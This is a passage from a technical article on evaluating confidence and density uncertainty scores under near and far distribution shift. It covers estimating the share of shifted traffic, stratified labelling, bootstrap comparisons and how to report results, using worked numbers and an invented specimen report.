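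It is still a conjecture that near shift is more common than far shift. Qian and colleagues based it on experience and did not publish a count. Their benchmark lists all the original out-of-scope messages from the three HINT3 chatbots as far shift, although Arora and colleagues say that these included questions about the same products. For example, one customer asked whether a diabetic patient could take a supplement.

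If the conjecture is right, benchmarks built from noise, textures or unrelated datasets favour density scores more than real traffic would. In the image results, for instance, ViM overtook MSP on far images but never on close ones.

### Shift arrives in bursts

A single value of π also doesn't show changes over time. The messages to the mattress shop were sent during a pandemic lockdown, and some customers asked how the shop could deliver under the restrictions. All four commercial and open-source platforms that Arora and colleagues tested treated these as requests to check a postal code. The wording was close to ordinary delivery questions, but the situation was new, so this was near shift caused by a news event.

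A launch can change who uses a chatbot. The Government Digital Service recruited the users for its first pilot. It then made the chatbot available in its app in March 2026 without publicity, according to its *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), and announced it in May. Like the network engineers, new users may know less about what the chatbot covers and so ask more out-of-scope questions, though no published figure confirms this for GOV.UK Chat.

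Other changes are gradual. The software company Elastic reports in *1 year and 1 million messages later* that people asked its assistants fundamentally different questions in December 2025 than in January, as regular users moved from giving simple instructions to asking for advice on system design. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show whether the assistants made more mistakes.

The inputs to a hospital's text classifier could change suddenly and stay changed when another clinic starts using it. The share of notes from the new clinic is easy to find because each note normally records where it came from. If the patient population changes at an existing clinic, the notes may have no label that marks the change.

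The average share of shifted inputs is a poor guide. Suppose 2% of inputs are shifted on 27 days of a month and 32% on the other three, for an average of 5%. In the earlier example of an unusual input A and an ambiguous input B, the system should decline B first when the shift share is below 14% and A first when it is above. An operator who used the monthly average would decline B first every day, which is the wrong order on the three days when shift causes the most trouble.

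### Estimating the shift share without labels

Suppose a detector flags every input whose density score is above some threshold. Some flagged inputs are shifted and others are false alarms, so

flag rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR,

where the true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of shifted inputs that the detector flags and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of in-domain inputs that it flags. Solving for π gives

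π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the detector flags 14% of traffic and has a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 80%, then π = (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 12%.

Developers can measure the false-positive rate on held-out in-domain inputs. The true-positive rate is harder to measure, because nobody has a sample of a shift they did not foresee. Since a higher true-positive rate gives a lower π, setting that rate to 1 gives a lower bound on π, here 0.09 / 0.95 = 9.5%.

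Real detectors are often far from that ideal. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) tests three systems on the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150. The table shows how the estimate would change with each system's true-positive rate, with the flag rate held at 14% and the false-positive rate at 5%.

| Assumed true-positive rate | Basis | Estimate of π |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | lower bound | 9.5% |
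| 86% | Claude, a large language model | 11% |
| 58% | RoBERTa, a smaller fine-tuned model | 17% |
| 36% | classifier based on word frequencies | 29% |
| 14% | lowest value the formula allows | 100% |

If nothing is known about the true-positive rate, a flag rate of 14% is compatible with any shift share from 9.5% to 100%. At the upper end, all traffic is shifted and the detector misses most of it.

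Near shift makes developers likely to underestimate π. Suppose 5% of traffic is far shift, of which the detector flags 95%, and 20% is near shift, of which it flags only 20%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector flags 12.5% of all traffic. A developer who measured a true-positive rate of 80% on a benchmark would estimate π at 10%, when it is 25%.

Even the lower bound holds only if the false-positive rate is the same in use as in testing. Live messages have more typing errors and slang than carefully written test examples, so a detector may flag more ordinary requests. If the real false-positive rate is 8%, the lower bound in the first example falls from 9.5% to 6.5%. Where possible, held-out inputs should therefore come from recent traffic that someone has checked.

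The formula is still useful for tracking changes. With the same detector, the flag rate would jump from 6.5% to 29% on the month's three bad days, which an operator would notice at once. The monthly average would be about 9%.

### Mixture-proportion estimation

Mixture-proportion estimation is the general problem of finding the share of one source in an unlabelled mixture, given a separate sample from that source. The main idea is that any group of inputs must make up at least (1 − π) times as much of the traffic as it does of the in-domain data, because shifted inputs can only add to the group. Therefore

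1 − π ≤ (share of traffic in the group) / (share of in-domain data in the group).

For example, if short questions about prices make up 40% of the in-domain sample but only 34% of traffic, then π is at least 1 − 34/40, or 15%. The detector's lower bound is a special case where the group is the unflagged inputs. These make up 95% of the in-domain data and 86% of traffic, so π is at least 1 − 86/95, which is again 9.5%.

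A group with no shifted inputs gives π exactly, so an estimator uses the group with the smallest ratio. When it compares many groups, the smallest ratio may be small partly by chance, which makes π look too large. A developer can avoid this by choosing the group on one half of the data and calculating its ratio on the other half.

The plug-in estimator of Narasimhan and colleagues applies the same principle by averaging its estimated ratio of traffic to in-domain data over inputs that are certain to be in-domain. But in their experiments, they used a random 5% of the in-domain test images for this.

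The shortcut is reasonable when the shifted images look quite different from in-domain ones. But if shifted inputs occur only where in-domain inputs also occur, the true average of the ratio over random in-domain inputs is 1, whatever the mixture, so the estimate of π would be zero. For near shift in text, choosing clear examples of supported requests is safer than drawing them at random.

All these methods also assume that the in-domain part of the traffic has not changed. If customers ask fewer questions about prices because a sale has ended, the ratio for that group falls even though every request is still familiar. The estimate then counts this ordinary seasonal change as shift.

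### Labelling a small sample of traffic

Even knowing π exactly is not enough to choose a score. With π = 12% and e_in = 5%, shifted inputs account for 21% of errors if e_out is 10% but 62% if e_out is 60%. Measuring these error rates requires labels.

A random sample would contain few shifted inputs and few errors. An operator can find more of both with the same number of labels by sampling separately from groups defined by the confidence and density scores, a method called stratified sampling:

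1. Record both scores and the model's answer for every input, including those that the system declines.
2. Choose a threshold for each score and divide the traffic into four groups.
3. Draw a random sample from each group, and have people label whether each input is shifted and whether the answer is wrong.
4. Multiply the results for each group by its share of all traffic, then add them up.

In the invented example below, people label 100 inputs from each group. "Unusual" inputs have a high density score, and "uncertain" ones have low confidence.

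| Group | Share of traffic | Shifted | of which wrong | In-domain | of which wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, confident | 70% | 2 | 1 | 98 | 3 |
| Typical, uncertain | 16% | 10 | 6 | 90 | 27 |
| Unusual, confident | 8% | 60 | 18 | 40 | 2 |
| Unusual, uncertain | 6% | 80 | 56 | 20 | 7 |

The shift share from step 4 is 0.70 · 0.02 + 0.16 · 0.10 + 0.08 · 0.60 + 0.06 · 0.80 = 12.6%. The same weights apply to the errors.

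| Quantity | Raw counts | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Shift share π | 38% | 12.6% |
| Error rate e_in | 16% | 8% |
| Error rate e_out | 53% | 51% |
| Error share ω | 68% | 48% |

The raw counts overstate the shift share threefold, because half the labeled inputs are unusual, while unusual inputs make up only 14% of traffic. The labels also give the missing true-positive rate, which is 76%, the share of shifted inputs that are unusual. Only 5% of in-domain inputs are unusual, and putting both rates into the detector formula again gives a shift share of 12.6%.

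Leaving out the inputs that both scores rate as safe would make both scores look better than they are. Although 96 of the 100 answers in that group were right, the group is so large that it contains 21% of all errors, and neither score ranks these errors as likely mistakes.

The safe group is also the largest source of uncertainty about π, because each shifted input found there adds 0.7 percentage points to the estimate. With 100 labels per group, the standard error of π is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 for a simple random sample of 400. Moving labels to the safe group until it has nearly half would reduce the standard error to about 1.0 points.

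These standard errors assume that inputs are independent, but inputs in real traffic are not. In the student support system, the most active tenth of participants sent 35% of the queries, and one person's questions tend to be similar. An operator should therefore sample from many users and calculate the standard errors from the variation between users. The operator should also sample every week, and label more inputs after a launch or a jump in the flag rate, so that data from a quiet month isn't used to describe a busy one.

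## How should results be reported?

A researcher who publishes a comparison of uncertainty scores can't know what mixture each reader's system will meet. The results should therefore let readers work out which score wins on their own traffic. A procedure that does this has five steps:

1. Give the number of inputs and the error rate for in-domain inputs and for each kind of shift.
2. Give separate figures for how well each score detects in-domain errors and shifted errors.
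3. Plot the difference between two scores against the shift share, with separate curves for near and far shift, and give the crossover point with its uncertainty.
4. Fix a threshold on held-out in-domain data, then report coverage and risk for each group at that threshold.
5. Disclose the tuning data of any hybrid, the reference set for its ranks and the exact definition of the metric.

The examples below use an invented classifier that sorts customer messages by topic. Its test set has 1,000 in-domain messages, and it gets 10% of them wrong. Another 500 are near-shift messages, which cover the same topics but come from a new country, and it gets 30% of them wrong. The last 500 are far-shift messages, such as job applications, which fit none of its topics, so they always count as errors.

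### Separate results for each group

Readers can calculate AUROC at any shift share by putting the two error rates and the four separations A_ii, A_si, A_is and A_ss into the earlier four-term formula. A single AUROC over a mixed test set is not enough to recover these six values.

A results table should also make clear which kind of shifted error it covers. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* distinguishes errors on in-domain inputs, on shifted inputs whose true label is in the model's label set, and on inputs whose true label is outside that set. Correct predictions on shifted inputs, which count against a density score, are possible only when the true label is in the set.

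Results in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* confirm the earlier warning against comparing near and far shift at different shift shares. MSP had an AURC of 0.533 when a CIFAR-100 classifier also received photographs of house numbers (far shift) and 0.312 when it also received CIFAR-10 images (near shift). The AURC is higher on house numbers because that set is larger, with 26,032 images compared with 10,000 for CIFAR-10. With about 6,600 correctly classified in-domain images in each test, the shift shares are roughly 80% and 60%. Even a perfect ranking would then have an AURC of 0.475 on house numbers and 0.236 on CIFAR-10, and MSP came closer to the perfect value on house numbers.

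When a shift varies in severity, as blur does, results should be reported separately for each level. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that accuracy among answered inputs fell further below the best achievable curve as shifts became more severe.

### A sweep without new model runs

A sweep over the shift share needs only one stored record per test input, with its group, its uncertainty scores and whether the prediction was right. The weights are the ones suggested earlier for tuning a hybrid, (1 − π)/n_in for each in-domain input and π/n_out for each shifted one. The steps for AURC are:

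1. Sort all inputs from least to most uncertain.
2. Go down the list and keep two running totals, the weight of all answered inputs and the weight of the wrong answers.
3. Divide the second total by the first to get the risk at each point. The first total is the coverage.
4. Multiply each input's weight by the risk at that point and add up the products.

Inputs with equal scores should enter together. To get the next point on the sweep, the researcher changes π and repeats the sums.

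Suppose that, at a single threshold on the confidence score, the model answers 90% of in-domain messages, and its wrong answers make up 5.5% of all in-domain messages. It also answers 64% of far-shift messages, all wrongly. If 10% of messages are far shift, coverage is 0.9 · 0.90 + 0.1 · 0.64 = 87.4%, and wrong answers make up 0.9 · 0.055 + 0.1 · 0.64 = 11.35% of all messages. The risk is 11.35 / 87.4, or 13%.

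Reweighting uses every stored prediction, whereas discarding inputs to build each mixture adds noise. But reweighting can't add information. At a shift share of 90%, the result depends almost entirely on the 500 far-shift messages, so the full set of 1,500 in-domain and far-shift messages is equivalent to only about 610 equally weighted ones.

The method also assumes that each group keeps its composition as its share changes. If the new country's messages later come mostly from business customers, the near-shift results no longer apply. The usual assumption is covariate shift, which *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes as a change in how common inputs are while the outcomes for a given input stay as likely as before. Reweighting by group doesn't need that assumption, because the researcher has labelled examples from both sources. The same paper warns that a shift can look harmless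 overall and still hide large losses for subpopulations whose labels are missing, so large subgroups should have their own rows.

### Uncertainty of the difference

A bootstrap estimates how much a result could vary by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the existing one. To compare two scores:

1. Draw n_in in-domain inputs and n_out shifted inputs with replacement, each from its own group.
2. Keep both scores and the correctness label of each drawn input together.
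3. Calculate the difference between the two scores at every shift share, and note any crossover points.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the differences at each shift share.

Drawing samples within each group keeps random changes in the mixture out of the results. Keeping the scores paired matters because both rank the same errors, so an unusually easy sample tends to help both. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.012 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard error of 0.0076. Treating them as independent would give 0.017. A lead of 0.02 is 2.6 standard errors when the correlation is included, but only 1.2 when it is ignored.

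Some resamples may have no crossover, or two. Leaving them out would make the crossover look more certain than it is, so the report should state what fraction of resamples they make up. The interval is often wide when one score has only a small lead, as in the earlier average over nine image datasets.

If one customer wrote many messages, the bootstrap should resample customers rather than messages. The bootstrap captures only the uncertainty from sampling test inputs. Measuring variation between training runs requires training the model several times, and a bootstrap over messages from one new country provides no evidence about another country.

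### Risk at a threshold fixed beforehand

A deployed system has one threshold, which the developer normally sets on in-domain data, so the test should use one threshold set the same way. *A Call to Reflect* set a threshold on CIFAR-100 validation images to keep risk below 15%. The guarantee held on ordinary test images but began to fail on corrupted ones.

Choosing thresholds on the test set can overstate how well a method performs. Li and colleagues tuned thresholds on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the shifted data, then tested on handwritten digits. Their combination of maximum softmax probability and a shift detector had an F1 of 26.0 with those thresholds, but 31.9 with the best thresholds for the test set.

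Results should report coverage alongside risk, because risk can be low only because the model declines almost every input. A change in coverage can also indicate shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) derives a coverage bound that holds with high probability on in-domain data and treats a violation as a sign of shift.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes PQ learning, a theoretical framework that also treats the groups separately. The goal is a low error on the shifted distribution and a low rejection rate on the training distribution. Neither number depends on how common shifted inputs are.

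### What to disclose

A report on a hybrid should say whether the tuning data contained shifted inputs, and from which sources. Li and colleagues disclose this. For each existing score, they chose the settings that gave the highest AUROC on validation data with both in-domain and shifted samples. A developer with only in-domain data might get worse results from the same scores. For rank-based hybrids, the report should also name the reference set.

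The metric's name is not enough. The definition should cover the coverage denominator, any truncation and the treatment of ties.

Numerical precision can also affect the comparison. When a classifier is very confident, many top probabilities round to exactly 1, so MSP can't rank those predictions. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, *A Call to Reflect* reports an AURC for MSP of 0.0035 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.00095 at 64-bit. The Mahalanobis distance had 0.0015, so it would beat MSP at 32-bit but lose at 64-bit, although the researchers tuned the networks for the two scores separately. The paper recommends using 64-bit precision or rescaling the network's outputs before the softmax.

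### How existing proposals combine the errors

Three proposals for joint evaluation agree that separate research fields should test their scores on the same task, but they combine the errors differently.

| | *A Call to Reflect* | *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | each kind of shift separately | any mixture of the three error types | in-domain with near or far shift |
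| Thresholds | one | one | two |
| Coverage counts | all tested inputs | all tested inputs | in-domain inputs only |
| Main metric | AURC | AURC, full and partial | best F1 and a risk-coverage area |

*A Call to Reflect* requires evaluations to use one metric that works for any score and reflects the classifier's accuracy, to cover many realistic kinds of shift, and to test whether scores detect the classifier's errors rather than the shift itself. Its separate tests come closest to the procedure above. But its test on entirely new classes removes in-domain mistakes, so a reader must combine that result with the in-domain one to judge a mixture.

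*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* instead measures risk and coverage on the whole shifted distribution. This matches what a user experiences, but the result applies only to that distribution. For high-stakes uses where low risk matters more than high coverage, the paper adds partial AURCs, which average the risk up to a chosen coverage. It also requires scores to be compared on the same classifier.

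Li and colleagues give the system two scores, each with its own threshold, and accept an input only if it passes both. DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. In this F1, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-domain and correct, and recall is the share of in-domain inputs that the system accepts and gets right. DS-AURC is the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each in-domain coverage, averaged over coverage. The table gives AURC for each score alone and DS-AURC for the two scores together (lower is better).

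| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.203 | 0.340 | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.368 | 0.465 | 0.355 |
| ImageNet, near | 0.241 | 0.252 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet, far | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.077 |

On far shifts from ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance reduces the area by 21%, even though the distance alone is no better than MSP. F1 rises only from 79.05 to 79.26 on the same test.

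Part of the gain comes from how the metrics are computed. When thresholds are chosen on the test set, a pair can never do worse than a single one, because the other threshold can be set to accept everything. The test on digits is stronger evidence because its thresholds came from validation data. The pair still scored higher, with an F1 of 26.0 against 24.9 for the better single score, but this was only one shift.

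### One headline number or a curve?

A single number makes it easy to compare many methods and keep a leaderboard. It also gives an overall ranking when a method changes the classifier itself. *A Call to Reflect* compares ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict correctness, with test-time dropout. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, but the classifier with dropout made fewer mistakes. On CIFAR-100, dropout was better overall as measured by AURC (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better). Three of the paper's four authors later worked with Traub to propose replacing AURC with AUGRC, which is also a single number.

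That argument does not apply when all the scores come from one fixed model, because accuracy is then the same for all of them. A headline number also depends on test set sizes. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues average F1 over two near-shift sets, one with 49,000 images and one with 5,879. Assuming 45,000 in-domain images, a system that accepts every input would have an F1 of 53 with the larger set and 77 with the smaller. The average is 64.87, exactly the result for two of the uncertainty scores they tested. MSP had 70.55, so a system that cannot detect errors would get most of the same F1.

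Their results for SURE, a training recipe for more reliable classifiers, also show how a single score can hide a trade-off. On CIFAR-100, SURE had a much lower in-domain AURC than ordinary training (0.045 against 0.062) but was worse at detecting both near and far shift with MSP. On the joint metric, SURE was better for near shift (0.199 against 0.202) and worse for far shift (0.393 against 0.368). If a leaderboard averaged these results, its ranking of the two methods would depend mainly on which shifted data it used.

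One compromise is to average the results over a stated range of mixtures, but the choice of range can also change which score looks best. In the invented comparison, the density score overtakes confidence in AUROC when far-shift messages reach 10% of traffic. Confidence leads by 0.015 when AUROC is averaged over far-shift shares from 0 to 20%, but density leads by 0.07 when the range extends to 50%.

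Averaging over every possible mixture still requires choosing how to space the mixtures, and that choice can change which score leads. Density leads by 0.12 when shift shares are evenly spaced from 0 to 100%, but confidence leads by 0.005 when error shares are evenly spaced instead.

An average is still useful if the researcher chooses the range before seeing the results and can justify it with estimates from real traffic. The researcher should report the average alongside the curve and publish the stored record for each input so that others can apply a different range.

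### A specimen report

The invented results below include 95% intervals from the paired bootstrap.

| Separation (AUROC) | Confidence | Density | Density minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain errors from in-domain correct | 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.14) |
| Near errors from in-domain correct | 0.84 | 0.80 | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) |
| Far errors from in-domain correct | 0.80 | 0.99 | +0.19 (0.16 to 0.22) |
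| In-domain errors from near correct | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.30 (−0.37 to −0.23) |
| Near errors from near correct | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.12 (−0.18 to −0.06) |
| Far errors from near correct | 0.70 | 0.96 | +0.26 (0.22 to 0.30) |

The sweep gives density's AUROC minus confidence's when one kind of shift is mixed with in-domain messages.

| Shift share π | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
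| Near shift | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.12 | none in any resample |
| Far shift | −0.16 | −0.07 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.15 | 10% (6% to 13%) |

For the last table, each score's threshold accepts 90% of in-domain messages.

| Group | Confidence: coverage | Confidence: risk | Density: coverage | Density: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 90% | 6.1% | 90% | 8.8% |
| Near shift | 76% | 22% | 68% | 25% |
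| Far shift | 64% | 100% | 3% | 100% |

At these thresholds, density has the lower risk once far-shift messages exceed about 4% of traffic, well below the AUROC crossover at 10%. With near shift, density never has the lower risk.

If the researcher had pooled all 2,000 test messages and published only one AUROC, density would have beaten confidence, 0.88 to 0.79. But for an operator whose traffic is 85% in-domain, 13% near shift and 2% far shift, reweighting the same predictions gives 0.83 for confidence and 0.72 for density. Out of 10,000 messages, the system would answer about 8,770 and get 810 wrong using confidence, and answer about 8,530 and get 900 wrong using density. An operator who relied on the pooled AUROC would therefore have chosen the worse score for their traffic.
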